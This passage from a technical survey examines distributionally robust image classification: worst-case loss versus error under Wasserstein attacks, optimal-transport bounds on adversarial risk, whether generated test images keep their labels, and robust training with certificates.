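The attack on the four inputs maximised the number of errors. The methods in the previous sections maximise cross-entropy instead, and the earlier logistic example showed that this uses some of the movement on inputs that are already wrong. The effect is large in the four-point example. With logistic loss, a margin equal to the distance from the boundary, and the radius still at 0.5, the dual calculation gives γ ≈ 0.98, so only inputs with margins below about 0.49 cross the boundary.

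| Distance from the boundary | Movement that maximises errors | Movement that maximises cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 for 73% of the mass | 0.39 |

The cross-entropy attack moves the nearest input most, although that input needed the least movement to be misclassified. Its worst-case distribution has an expected loss of 0.717 and an error of 50%, no higher than the pointwise attack's. The distribution with an error of 93% lies within the same radius of the same data but has a lower expected loss, 0.672.

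Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, study how this mismatch affects comparisons between classifiers. They call cross-entropy and similar criteria surrogate losses because these stand in for the error count, which is hard to optimise by gradient methods. Their first theorem shows that worst-case loss and worst-case error always rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss is itself an error count, apart from a positive multiplier and a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, because it varies with the classifier's confidence even among correct answers.

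The conflict arises even without an adversary. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 95% of inputs and 0.4 on the rest. Its error is 5% and its average cross-entropy is 0.055. A second classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every input makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.511. The proof extends such cases to positive radii by placing the inputs so far apart that an adversary with a limited budget can hardly exploit the space between them.

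The paper's second theorem shows that, at every positive radius, there are data and two classifiers such that one has the lower worst-case surrogate loss but an error close to 100%, while the other has an error of zero. The result covers cross-entropy, the hinge loss and several other common losses.

For example, suppose there are ten digit classes, every picture in the reference distribution shows a 7, and each of two classifiers gives the same output for every picture. Classifier A gives "7" a probability of 0.49 and "1" a probability of 0.51, so it is always wrong, with a loss of 0.713. Classifier B gives "7" a probability of 0.109 and every other digit 0.099, so it is always right, but with a loss of 2.216. Moving the pictures changes neither output, so A has the lower worst-case loss and the higher worst-case error at any radius.

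Both theorems allow arbitrary classifiers, so they don't establish how often the two criteria rank trained networks differently. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the ordinary test set. In one pair, the network with the higher accuracy under attack also had the higher cross-entropy at every plotted value of p. Le and colleagues also produced reversals for all eight pairs, but only by choosing a single image as the whole reference distribution for each pair. These constructed cases show that trained networks can behave as the second theorem describes, but not how often they do.

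For a single input, the size of the loss is sometimes enough to tell whether the classifier is right. With K classes, a correct answer has a cross-entropy below ln K, and a wrong answer has one of at least ln 2. With ten classes, the answer is therefore wrong if the loss is above 2.303, right if it is below 0.693, and possibly either in between.

Each misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, so the error rate can't exceed the expected loss divided by ln 2. If the worst-case expected loss within some radius is 0.2, the worst-case error rate within that radius is at most 29%. But a high worst-case loss doesn't guarantee many errors, because an average of 1.0 could come from 5% of the inputs, each with a loss of 20.

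Bai and colleagues offer a sharper conversion. If correct answers have an average loss of C and wrong answers have an average loss of W, their bound on the fall in accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{\text{rise in worst-case loss}}{W-C}.$$

With C = 0.1 and W = 2.1, a rise of 0.4 would mean a fall of at most 20 percentage points. The formula assumes that, for small δ, an attack hardly changes the distribution of inputs within the correctly classified group or within the misclassified group. This is a strong assumption, because an adversary can usually move correctly classified inputs by a distance proportional to δ without causing them to be misclassified. The approximation also gets worse as δ grows. For pointwise attacks at a standard limit, Bai and colleagues found that the measured accuracy of some networks was below the supposed lower bound.

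### Attacks that aim at errors

Bai and colleagues also built a distributional version of PGD. At each step, it moves every image in a direction that raises the loss, and how far an image moves depends on the length of its gradient. It then scales the movements back so the test set as a whole stays within the radius.

One test compared distributional and pointwise attacks on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist pointwise attacks. With a limit of 8/255 under the maximum norm, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strong pointwise attack called AutoAttack reduced average accuracy to 57.7%. A distributional attack has more freedom, so its true worst case does at least as much damage as a pointwise attack. With cross-entropy loss, however, the distributional attack failed to use that freedom to cause errors and reduced accuracy only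 to 61.3%. With a rectified loss, which is zero for every image that is already misclassified, it reduced accuracy to 45.5%.

Le and colleagues extend the idea by separating the search for harmful inputs from the decision about how much probability to move to them. The search starts from each correctly classified image and selects the rival classes with the highest scores. For each rival, it takes up to 16 steps in the direction that most raises the rival's score relative to the correct class's score. If the classifier's answer changes, the search repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one to find a point close to the boundary, and it keeps the nearest error it finds.

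The second stage is a linear program that chooses how much of each original image's probability to send to each candidate, to maximise the total error within the budget. This is the calculation from the four-point example, applied to thousands of images. The classifier's error on the resulting distribution is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly for one network on each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000. The limits are 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, again under the maximum norm.

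| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.6 | 65.5 | 52.9 |
| Pointwise (AutoAttack) | 55.5 | 27.7 | 25.3 |
| Wasserstein-2, attack of Bai and colleagues | 46.7 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| The same attack with the linear program | 31.4 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Wasserstein-2, search of Le and colleagues | 25.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Changing the constraint from pointwise to average movement removes more than half of the CIFAR-10 network's remaining accuracy, and most of the other two networks' accuracy. The new search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks tested at p = 2. Its average for the ten CIFAR-10 networks was 29.5%, compared with 33.6% for the best alternative, and it ran in less than half the time.

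Adding the linear program to the older attack gained 6 to 15 percentage points, but this doesn't measure the effect of better allocation alone, because the new version could also use candidates from a search with four times the limit and points refined by repeated halving, both of which the original attack lacked. In a separate comparison of four attacks on the three datasets at p = 1 and 2, refinement alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points. Splitting an image's probability explains almost none of the gain, since only one image ever has to be split.

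The new search takes 16 steps, each a quarter of the limit, so it reaches at most four times the limit. Errors beyond that distance could reduce accuracy further. For CIFAR, where the limit is 8/255, the search can change a pixel value by up to about 0.13, which is far more noticeable than the changes the pointwise limit permits.

The threat determines which of the two figures matters. If someone sends altered pictures to a filter and a reviewer may inspect any of them, none can look suspicious, so the pointwise limit is the natural choice. If conditions change across a whole population, some inputs may change much more than others, so an average limit is more realistic. Even then, no ordinary change in the weather or the camera would distribute changes among the inputs as efficiently as the linear program does.

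### Errors that no classifier can avoid

The attacks described so far target a fixed classifier. Theoretical work uses optimal transport to determine how low the error under attack could be if the classifier could adapt.

In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2021) study classifiers with two classes. They represent a classifier as the region of the input space where the answer is class 1, and the answer is class 0 everywhere else. They first prove that several definitions of adversarial risk, the error rate under attack, agree under mild technical conditions. One definition is the probability that an input lies within ε of a wrong answer. Another is the error rate under the worst map that moves no input farther than ε, and a third is the error rate under the worst distribution in an infinity-Wasserstein ball. The conditions are needed because expanding a well-behaved region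 by ε can produce a set whose probability is undefined in the usual theory.

They then consider the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could achieve. If the classes are equally common and have input distributions p₀ and p₁, it is

$$\tfrac12\left[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\right].$$

Here D_ε is an optimal transport cost. The cost of matching an input of one class with an input of the other is 0 if they are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise, so D_ε is the share of the mass that can't be matched within 2ε. Two inputs within 2ε of each other can both move to the midpoint, where they look identical, so any classifier must get one of them wrong.

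For example, let class 0 have half its mass at 0 and half at 3, let class 1 have half at 1 and half at 10, and let ε = 0.5. Only the inputs at 0 and 1 can be matched, so D_ε is 0.5 and the lowest possible risk is 25%. The adversary achieves this by moving both to 0.5. Half of each class is then at the same point, so any classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of the total mass.

Pydi and Jog also show that in ordinary Euclidean space this contest has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of shifted class distributions and a decision region such that neither the adversary nor the classifier could do better by changing its choice alone. The order of their moves doesn't matter, and this remains true in more general spaces if every two points have a point halfway between them. In those spaces, if the classes are equally frequent, the theorem guarantees that a worst pair of distributions exists,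 but not a best decision region. If the frequencies are unequal, it guarantees neither, although near-optimal choices always exist.

These results depend on two classes, the error count as the loss, a pointwise limit and a completely free choice of decision region. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) relaxes several of these conditions. It allows any number of classes K and many transport costs, including the squared distance of the penalised problem. Its classifiers give each class a probability, and the loss is one minus the probability of the correct class.

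The adversary's problem reduces to sorting inputs into groups of at most K and moving each group towards a common location. This is a multimarginal transport problem, which matches several distributions at once instead of two. Suppose the data consist of two inputs from different classes, with equal mass and a distance D between them. Moving both to the midpoint incurs a penalty of D²/(8γ) and forces an expected error of one half, so the adversary merges them whenever D is less than 2√γ.

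García Trillos and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if labels cannot change, leaving a point in place has zero transport cost, and the cost function satisfies some continuity and compactness conditions. Solving the transport problem and its dual gives both the worst-case distribution and the best classifier. When a radius replaces the penalty, they describe their argument for the link for general p as formal and omit the details.

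An equilibrium distribution differs from the samples a stress test produces. FlowDRO searches for inputs that are bad for one particular classifier, and another classifier may handle them easily. At equilibrium, the difficulty comes from overlap between the classes, so switching classifiers can't remove it. Cheng and colleagues seek something closer to an equilibrium when they update the classifier and the particles together. But neither theory covers their setting, because a neural network can't represent every decision region and its training uses cross-entropy. They also treat the problem as different depending on whether the classifier or the adversary moves first, with separate convergence results for each case.

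### Wasserstein distance inside a single picture

Some adversarial attacks also use Wasserstein distance, but between two images rather than between two distributions of inputs. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats each image as a distribution of brightness over a grid of pixels, with the total brightness scaled to 1. The distance between two images depends on how much brightness must move to turn one into the other, and how far it must move. For example, moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1.

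The pixel-level Wasserstein distance suits shifts, rotations and distortions. If a black image has one white pixel, moving that pixel by one place or by ten produces the same Euclidean distance, because either way one pixel goes dark and another lights up. The Wasserstein distance is ten times larger for the longer move. Conversely, spreading an image's brightness evenly may change each pixel only a little but can require moving brightness a long way.

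Wong and colleagues' attack is PGD with a limit on Wasserstein distance instead of the usual limit. After each step, the program has to find the nearest image within that limit, which is itself an optimisation problem. They add an entropy term that makes an approximate solution fast to compute, and they let brightness move only short distances across the image. At a distance of 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

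*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that images from the older, approximate method were always much closer to the originals, measured by exact distance, than the limit allowed. The older attack's results may therefore understate how much damage a given limit permits.

The Wasserstein attack of Wong and colleagues is pointwise, since it perturbs each image within the same limit and does not use the distribution of images. They note that Sinha and colleagues instead use Wasserstein distance to perturb the data distribution. The two uses are compatible. A distributional attack needs some distance between individual images, and the pixel-level Wasserstein distance could replace the Euclidean one. Shifting a digit sideways would then count as a smaller change than scattering grey specks across the background, but each search step would require much more computation.

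## What do the generated images show about classifiers, and are they real errors?

A generated picture exposes a real error only if the classifier gives the wrong answer for the picture as it now looks. The published experiments move a picture, keep its original label, and count any other answer as an error, even if the picture no longer matches that label. What the results show about classifiers therefore depends on how the error rates compare with those of a simpler attack, and on how many moved pictures still match their labels.

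### FlowDRO on colour photographs

The most detailed figures come from the 2023 FlowDRO paper. Xu and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older convolutional image network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and then kept it fixed. They trained three flow blocks, each with γ = 10, to move 192-number codes in ways that increased the network's cross-entropy, then applied the resulting map to test pictures.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard pointwise attack. In the Euclidean version, each step follows the gradient of the loss, and the attack shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds the limit. In the maximum-norm version, each step raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, depending only on the sign of the gradient for that value, and the attack cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the limit. They gave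 all three attacks the same mean squared pixel change over the test set.

| Test pictures | Average loss | Accuracy | Loss per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.03 | 87.02% | 15.6 |
| PGD, Euclidean | 6.22 | 61.44% | 16.1 |
| PGD, maximum norm | 10.51 | 41.57% | 18.0 |
| FlowDRO | 32.32 | 24.22% | 42.6 |

The last column divides the average loss by the error rate. If right answers contribute almost nothing to the loss, the result is the average loss of a wrong answer. On that assumption, the network was already extremely overconfident before any attack. It classified 87% of the unchanged pictures correctly, yet its average loss on them was close to 2.30, the loss of a classifier that gives every class a probability of 10%.

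FlowDRO caused the most errors, and the network was much more confident in them. A loss of 42.6 means the network gave the correct class a probability of less than one in a billion billion. The map presumably kept moving some pictures the network already got wrong, as attacks on cross-entropy tend to do, so FlowDRO's loss was five times that of Euclidean PGD even though it caused only about twice as many errors.

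### Was projected gradient descent a fair opponent?

Matching the attacks on mean squared movement is sensible, but FlowDRO can spread that movement unevenly across the images and PGD can't, so it wouldn't be surprising if FlowDRO had some advantage. The distributional version of PGD that Bai and colleagues built can also do this and would have been a closer match.

The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues don't report the common budget, the number of PGD steps or the step size. The two PGD results also suggest that the attack was much weaker than it could have been. If the maximum-norm version changes a picture by a Euclidean distance r, a Euclidean attack with a limit of r could make the same change, or any other change of that length. A well-run Euclidean attack should therefore do about as much damage or more for the same amount of movement. Here the Euclidean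 version left accuracy at 61%, compared with 42% for the maximum-norm version. Variation in r from picture to picture could explain a small reversal, but is unlikely to explain one of 19 percentage points.

*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) reports an attack that reduced the accuracy of a well-known, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 44.98%, with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255. VGG-16 kept 41.57% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training, although undefended networks usually fall close to zero at 8/255. Either the limit used for VGG-16 was much smaller, or PGD was ineffective within it.

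PGD's budget was probably not much smaller than the standard limit of 8/255, because of the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Xu and colleagues measure pixel change from the original test picture, so this error counts towards FlowDRO's total and hence towards the budget they gave PGD. The standard limit allows a root mean square change of at most 0.031 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An autoencoder that compresses pictures sixteenfold could easily have an error that large. If this one did, PGD had at least the standard budget and should have left the classifier with very few correct answers.

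The network's overconfidence may be part of the reason. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the wrong classes shrinks, so for some pictures it may have been too small for the program to use properly. This would also explain why the maximum-norm version, which uses only the sign of the gradient, did better than the Euclidean version. Nothing in the paper confirms or rules out this explanation.

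Reconstruction can also inflate FlowDRO's own result, because the fall in accuracy from 87% to 24% includes any errors caused by decoding. If decoding alone had reduced accuracy to 70%, for example, the flow would account for a fall of 46 percentage points instead of 63. Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy for pictures that were encoded and decoded without being moved by the flow.

The experiment shows that one trained map can change the network's answer on most test pictures, without a separate search for each. It doesn't establish that the map is a stronger attack than PGD. That would require comparing the map with a PGD run that uses enough steps, several random starting points and a loss that still gives useful gradients when the network is very confident.

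### Handwritten digits

A smaller test used only the digits 0 and 8. Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network to 99% accuracy, then trained three flow blocks with γ = 5 on 16-number codes of the digits. They decoded the moved codes before classifying them. They compared FlowDRO with the discrete linear program, adding Gaussian blurring to the latter so that it could produce new samples. With 200 or 500 training digits, the classifier had lower accuracy and higher loss on FlowDRO's samples than on the linear program's, at the same or a smaller Wasserstein-2 distance.

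FlowDRO should win this comparison, because the linear program maximises the overlap between the two classes regardless of the network under test. The program creates this overlap by moving part of the probability of class 0 onto real training pictures of 8s, or the reverse. A network that classifies such a picture as an 8 is then counted as wrong, because the picture's label is now 0.

FlowDRO has no such restriction, but its moves can have the same result. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained three blocks with γ = 1 against LeNet, a small digit classifier, using all ten digits. They plotted the moves with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. Digits at the edge of one cloud of points tended to move to the edge of another. In the images, most of the visible change was in the strokes rather than the background.

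Xu and colleagues explain that such moves have a low transport cost and can raise the loss greatly. This agrees with the logistic example, in which the inputs nearest the decision boundary cross first. However, each cloud in the plot consists of pictures of one digit, so a 0 that moves into the cloud of 8s may have become an 8. The plot gives a reason to check this but can't settle it, because t-SNE distorts distances.

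### A classifier that reads codes

Cheng and colleagues (2025) updated the classifier while computing the worst case. Their MNIST run used 1,000 training digits, 32-number codes and γ = 8. Their CIFAR-10 run used 2,000 training pictures, 200 from each class, and 256-number codes. They don't state γ for CIFAR-10.

Cheng and colleagues then applied the learned map to test pictures. For each of five classes, they show the picture whose pixel values changed most, with a row of intermediate pictures. They made these by decoding evenly spaced points on the straight line between the old code and the new one, so the intermediate pictures are not stages of the search. The original classifier's answers appear at the ends of each row, with wrong answers in red. They describe the digits as changing in semantically meaningful ways towards a different class.

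These examples show what the map can do, but not how often it causes errors. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives an error rate for the full test set, which for MNIST contains 10,000 pictures. The examples were chosen because their pixels changed the most, so they are the pictures most likely to have turned into something else. A typical test picture may have changed much less and kept both its label and the classifier's original answer.

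The classifier in these experiments takes codes as input, not the pictures shown, so an ordinary image classifier might classify the same picture differently. For instance, the code could have moved in a direction that changes the small classifier's output but barely changes the decoded picture.

The map was trained to raise the loss of the updated classifier, but the answers shown come from the original one, so the errors have transferred from one classifier to another. The two classifiers have the same architecture and starting point, so they may share a weakness. But if a moved 4 now looks like a 9, every good classifier will change its answer too. Transfer alone therefore can't show whether the classifiers share a weakness or the image now looks like a different digit.

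Because the map receives each picture's true label, it can also produce a high error rate by moving each digit far enough towards another digit, without revealing any flaw in the classifier.

### When a 0 becomes an 8

FlowDRO's privacy experiment shows the difficulty. The goal is to release a picture of a digit while preventing a classifier from recognising the digit. A flow trained against LeNet caused many more classification errors than Gaussian or Laplace noise of the same average size. Xu and colleagues explain that the flow makes meaningful changes, such as turning a 0 into an 8, whereas the noise only blurs the picture slightly.

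Changing a 0 so that it looks like an 8 is a success for privacy. In the robustness experiments, a classifier would be marked wrong for answering "8" to the same picture. But if nobody looking at the picture can tell it was a 0, "8" is the right answer.

Even the best possible classifier would do badly on such a test. Suppose each input is a single number x, and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at 1 and −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of x and is wrong 2.3% of the time. If its probabilities are also correct, its margin for the class centred at 1 is 8x. By the earlier rule for linear classifiers, the adversary moves an input of that class across the boundary if the input is within 4γ of the boundary.

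At γ = 0.25, half of the class ends up on the wrong side, so the measured error rises from 2.3% to 50%. An input that starts at 0.9 ends at about −1.1, in the middle of the other class. Only about one in 6,600 ordinary inputs near that point belongs to the class centred at 1. The adversary has moved the inputs so far that their labels are almost certainly wrong, and correcting these "errors" would make the classifier worse on ordinary inputs.

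For a picture that began as a 0, the table compares a classifier's score under the old label with the real outcome.

| What people see after the move | Classifier's answer | Score against the old label | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a 0 | 0 | Correct | Correct |
| Still a 0 | 8 | Error | Error |
| Now an 8 | 8 | Error | Correct |
| Now an 8 | 0 | Correct | Error |
| No clear digit | 0 or 8 | Correct or error | No right answer |

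Keeping the old label can therefore count a good answer as an error. It would also make a classifier that still answered "0" for a clear 8 look robust.

### Can smaller moves keep the label?

The obvious remedy is a smaller γ. In the example with two bell curves, setting γ = 0.05 leaves only 5.5% of each class on the wrong side. For a perfect classifier, the extra errors are still mostly changes of label, but there are far fewer of them.

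A small γ is more useful when the classifier has a real fault. Suppose its boundary is at 0.3 instead of 0, so it misclassifies inputs of the upper class between 0 and 0.3. With γ = 0.05, the adversary moves an input from 0.4 to about 0.05. The classifier gives the wrong answer there, since the original label is still more likely, with a probability of 59%. With γ = 0.25, the same input moves to −1.6, far inside the other class. The larger γ gives a higher loss but moves the input past the region where the classifier is wrong.

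Cheng and colleagues don't report the scale of their MNIST codes, so it is hard to say whether γ = 8 is small for them. Training a variational autoencoder favours codes in which each number has a variance of about 1. If that held exactly for these 32-number codes, two unrelated digits would typically be about 8 apart, and moving a code that far would incur a penalty of 8²/16 = 4. The move would be worthwhile if it raised the loss by more than 4, for example by lowering the probability of the correct digit from nearly 1 to less than 2%. The adversary could then replace a digit with an unrelated one. The real codes may have a different scale, so measured distances between digits would be more informative than γ.

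### Do codes make the changes more plausible?

Another reply is that distances between codes are more meaningful than distances between pixels, so moving codes should give more natural pictures. Researchers often call a misclassified picture of this kind an on-manifold adversarial example, where the manifold is the small part of all possible images that look realistic. The idea is that such a picture could turn up in ordinary use, unlike a photograph with an artificial pattern added.

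A realistic image can still have the wrong label, though. A faint pattern on a picture of a 0 usually leaves the 0 easy to read, but moving the picture's code towards the 8s can produce a realistic 8. The better the autoencoder represents the differences between digits, the easier it is to change one digit into another by moving its code.

Using codes doesn't guarantee realistic images either. The penalty depends on how far a code has moved from its starting point, so a move into a region without training codes is penalized no more than an equally long move into a region full of them. In the empty region, the decoder may produce a blur or a malformed object. Attacks that limit distance in a latent space are now common, but *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human studies of altered images, still requires people to confirm the result. Under its definition, an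 attack succeeds only if most people would still give the image its original label, the model disagrees with that label, and the image looks no more modified than a real one.

### Stress scenarios with a computable answer

A worst-case sample can be useful even if it is not an adversarial example. An engineer may want to see hard conditions whether or not they resemble the original input. The original label is then unnecessary, as long as the correct label for the new input is available from another source.

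One experiment by Cheng and colleagues already works this way. They drew 200 points from a square and trained a model to predict the value of a known function, exp(−2|x|²), at each point x. When the adversary moves a point, the loss compares the model's prediction with the function's value at the new position, so every large loss is a real prediction error.

Simulators could do the same for more realistic systems. A driving simulator can record where a pedestrian stands after the scene has changed, and a power-flow program can calculate whether a grid survives a new combination of demand and faults. Photographs come with no such program, so people have to decide what a changed picture shows.

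### What people see in generated test images

The best available evidence about labels comes from related methods for testing image classifiers, and it varies widely. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses a generative network to make pictures close to a classifier's decision boundary. Its main method mixes the code of one class with that of a rival class and searches for the least mixing that changes the classifier's prediction. Automatic filters then discard pictures that have changed too much, and human reviewers judge whether the rest are plausible members of their class.

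The reviewers judged 25 cases per setting. With the ordinary generator, they accepted only 44% of the MNIST cases and 52% of the CIFAR-10 cases, even after the automatic filters. They accepted 92% for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A search for the smallest harmful change resembles a worst-case search with a small γ, so the MNIST result suggests that small moves and automatic checks may not be enough. However, some rejected pictures may have been malformed from the start, because the method begins with generated digits rather than real ones.

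Merabishvili and colleagues then pulled the codes towards the generator's average code, a technique called truncation. If w is a code and w̄ is the average, the new code is

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w),$$

where a smaller ψ gives more typical pictures but less variety. The best setting, ψ = 0.6, raised acceptance to 80% on MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10. With 25 cases per setting, each percentage is uncertain by up to about 20 points either way. The improvement on MNIST is large enough to be credible, although 80% is the best of several settings. The improvement on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance.

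Generated changes can also preserve labels very well. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language models and diffusion models to alter existing images in ways meant to preserve their labels. People checked 300 altered ImageNet images and found only one that had lost its label. For driving scenes, the altered images kept the road in 98.9% of the cases on which the reviewers agreed, and kept pedestrians in 84.6%. The pedestrian figure is based on only 13 cases, two of which failed.

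Much of the contrast probably comes from what the changes are meant to do. *DILLEMA* starts with changes that should preserve the label and then checks whether the classifier fails. A worst-case map's objective rewards any change that raises the loss, and changing the object's class is often an efficient way to raise it. The type of image also matters, because one extra stroke can turn a 0 into an 8, while few small changes turn a photograph of a truck into one of a horse.

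The human study by Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people can see that a picture has been altered, not whether its label is correct. In six experiments, 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered ImageNet pictures on a five-point scale. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, including one that adjusts latent codes directly. An attack passed if the average ratings of real and altered pictures were demonstrably within 0.2 points of each other. None passed, and even the best attack left a much wider gap.

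The pictures can still serve as stress tests despite that result. If a person notices that a truck has an odd colour but has no doubt that it is a truck, a classifier that labels it a horse has made a real error. The result does weaken the common claim that pictures from a good generative model automatically look unaltered. None of these studies tested FlowDRO or the map of Cheng and colleagues, so their acceptance rates may not apply to either method.

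### What a convincing test would report

According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), many studies display generated inputs to show that they look natural, and some also report how many a person judged valid. Others use the average distance from the original as evidence that the inputs are valid. For a worst-case map, distance is a poor substitute for human judgement, because some images can move much farther than the average and even a short move may change which digit an image shows.

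A better test would apply the map to the whole test set and report the error rate before and after. The "before" rate should come from pictures decoded from the unmoved codes. A second control would move each code the same distance as the map does, but in a random direction. If random movement caused nearly as many errors, the map would show little that is specific to the classifier.

People would then label a random sample of the moved pictures without seeing the originals, the old labels or the classifier's answers. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses three measures that would work here: the share of pictures that keep their original label, a realism score from 0 to 1, and the share for which reviewers are unsure. The sample should include pictures that the classifier supposedly got right, since some of those may also have changed class. It should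 also include decoded pictures that were not moved, to show how often reviewers disagree without an attack.

Human labels could substantially change the headline result. FlowDRO's accuracy of 24.22% means that VGG-16 gave an answer other than the old label for 75.8% of the pictures. If, for illustration, 52% of those pictures had kept their label, the acceptance rate that Merabishvili and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 without truncation, then genuine errors on pictures that kept their label would make up 39% of all the pictures. That is about half of the reported error, but still three times the 13% error on unchanged pictures.

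Repeating the measurements at several values of γ would show where the test is most informative. As γ rises, the classifier's predictions change more often, but probably fewer images still match their original label. The share of images that still match their label but are misclassified may therefore rise and then fall. An engineer looking for faults would want samples from near the peak, which could be at a much smaller γ than the one with the highest loss.

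Such a study can be inexpensive. With 400 pictures, a percentage is uncertain by at most about 5 points either way, if the reviewers largely agree. Fazlija and colleagues report that one of their studies cost about £215, including payments to people who failed the initial checks. Naming a digit or an animal is also easier than judging whether someone has altered a photograph.

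## Does training against the generated distribution make a classifier more robust?

Robust training repeats two steps. An adversary moves the training inputs to places where the current classifier has a high loss, and the program then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower the loss at those places. For the penalised problem, the quantity to minimise is

$$V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ell_\gamma(\theta,x)\right],$$

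where ℓ_γ(θ, x) is the envelope from the earlier sections, the best score the adversary can reach from x, now treated as a function of θ as well.

A model with a single parameter shows what this can achieve. Let the input x follow a standard normal distribution, let the outcome be y = x plus independent standard normal noise, and let the model predict θx, with a loss of half the squared error. Ordinary training gives θ = 1 and an expected loss of 0.5. The adversary can change x but not y. Moving an input by u shifts the prediction by θu, so a steeper slope gives the adversary more leverage. Solving the inner problem gives

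$$V(\theta)=\frac{(1-\theta)^2+1}{2(1-\gamma\theta^2)}.$$

At γ = 0.5 the best slope is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, so robust training flattens the model. Its loss on ordinary inputs rises from 0.50 to 0.59, while V falls from 1.00 to 0.71.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how far the inputs move in practice. The worst-case loss within a radius of δ = 0.5 is 1.13 for the ordinary model and 0.95 for the robust one, but within a radius of 0.1 it is 0.61 for the ordinary model and 0.65 for the robust one. The losses are equal at a radius of about 0.2, and below that the ordinary model is better even in the worst case. Anyone who claims that training made a model more robust therefore has to give the range of radii over which it did.

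### Solving the inner problem first

Sinha and colleagues introduced the nested version of this game in 2017. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a training input x with its label.
2. Run gradient ascent from x, for 15 steps in their experiments, to find an approximately best destination v.
3. Update the classifier by θ ← θ − τ∇_θℓ(θ, v), where τ is a step size.

The third step treats v as fixed, although the best destination depends on θ. This is correct if v is the only best destination. A slight change in v leaves the score unchanged to first order, so the gradient of the loss at v is also the gradient of the envelope.

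Sinha and colleagues prove that when γ < 1/L, so that each score has a single peak, the average squared gradient of V falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Inaccuracy in the inner search leaves an error that more rounds don't remove. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other forms of adversarial training.

A two-dimensional test shows how the smoothness of the activation functions affects robust training. One class fills a disc, the other surrounds it, and an empty ring separates them. About 70% of the points lie in the disc, so a robust classifier should place its boundary towards the outside of the ring. With smooth activation functions, robust training produced a nearly circular boundary, pushed outwards. With ReLU activations, it also moved the boundary outwards but made it lopsided, because the search is not guaranteed to find the worst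 destinations for such a network.

### A certificate, and its price

Sinha and colleagues also give an upper bound on the worst-case loss for the true distribution P, which they call a certificate. For losses of bounded size, it has the form

$$\max_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta,x)]\ \le\ \frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\gamma(\theta,x_i)+e_n .$$

The first two terms are the dual formula applied to the n training inputs. The last term, e_n, accounts for the difference between the sample and P. With high probability, the bound holds simultaneously for every classifier in the chosen class and every radius. It therefore holds for the classifier that training selects, even though training used the same data.

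The term e_n is a serious problem for large networks. It is roughly proportional to √(d/n) for a model with d parameters and n training examples. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, that factor is about 4 before any constants, while a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of 2.30. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave e_n out of their plots. In the test with the disc, the remaining terms almost matched the measured worst-case loss near the radius reached in training.

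An engineer can avoid e_n by applying the dual formula to a held-out test set. The result bounds the classifier's average loss on those particular images under any distributional attack within the radius, and under pointwise attacks with the same limit δ.

Both forms require the true maximum for every input, which is why they need a small γ. In the earlier logistic example, with γ = 5.5 and a margin of 2.5, gradient ascent found a score of 0.11 when the best was 0.31. A certificate computed from such searches can be too low, so it isn't a guaranteed bound. A small γ avoids this problem, and the bound is still valid at a large radius, but it is loose. For the earlier forecaster, γ = 0.1 gives a bound of 1.81 at a radius of 0.5, where the true worst case is 1.125.

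In the MNIST experiments, the guarantee weakened quickly as γ increased. The score failed to be strongly concave for 2% of the training images in the main run, where γ ≈ 1.36 in the convention used here, and for more than 10% when γ was doubled.

### Updating classifier and inputs together

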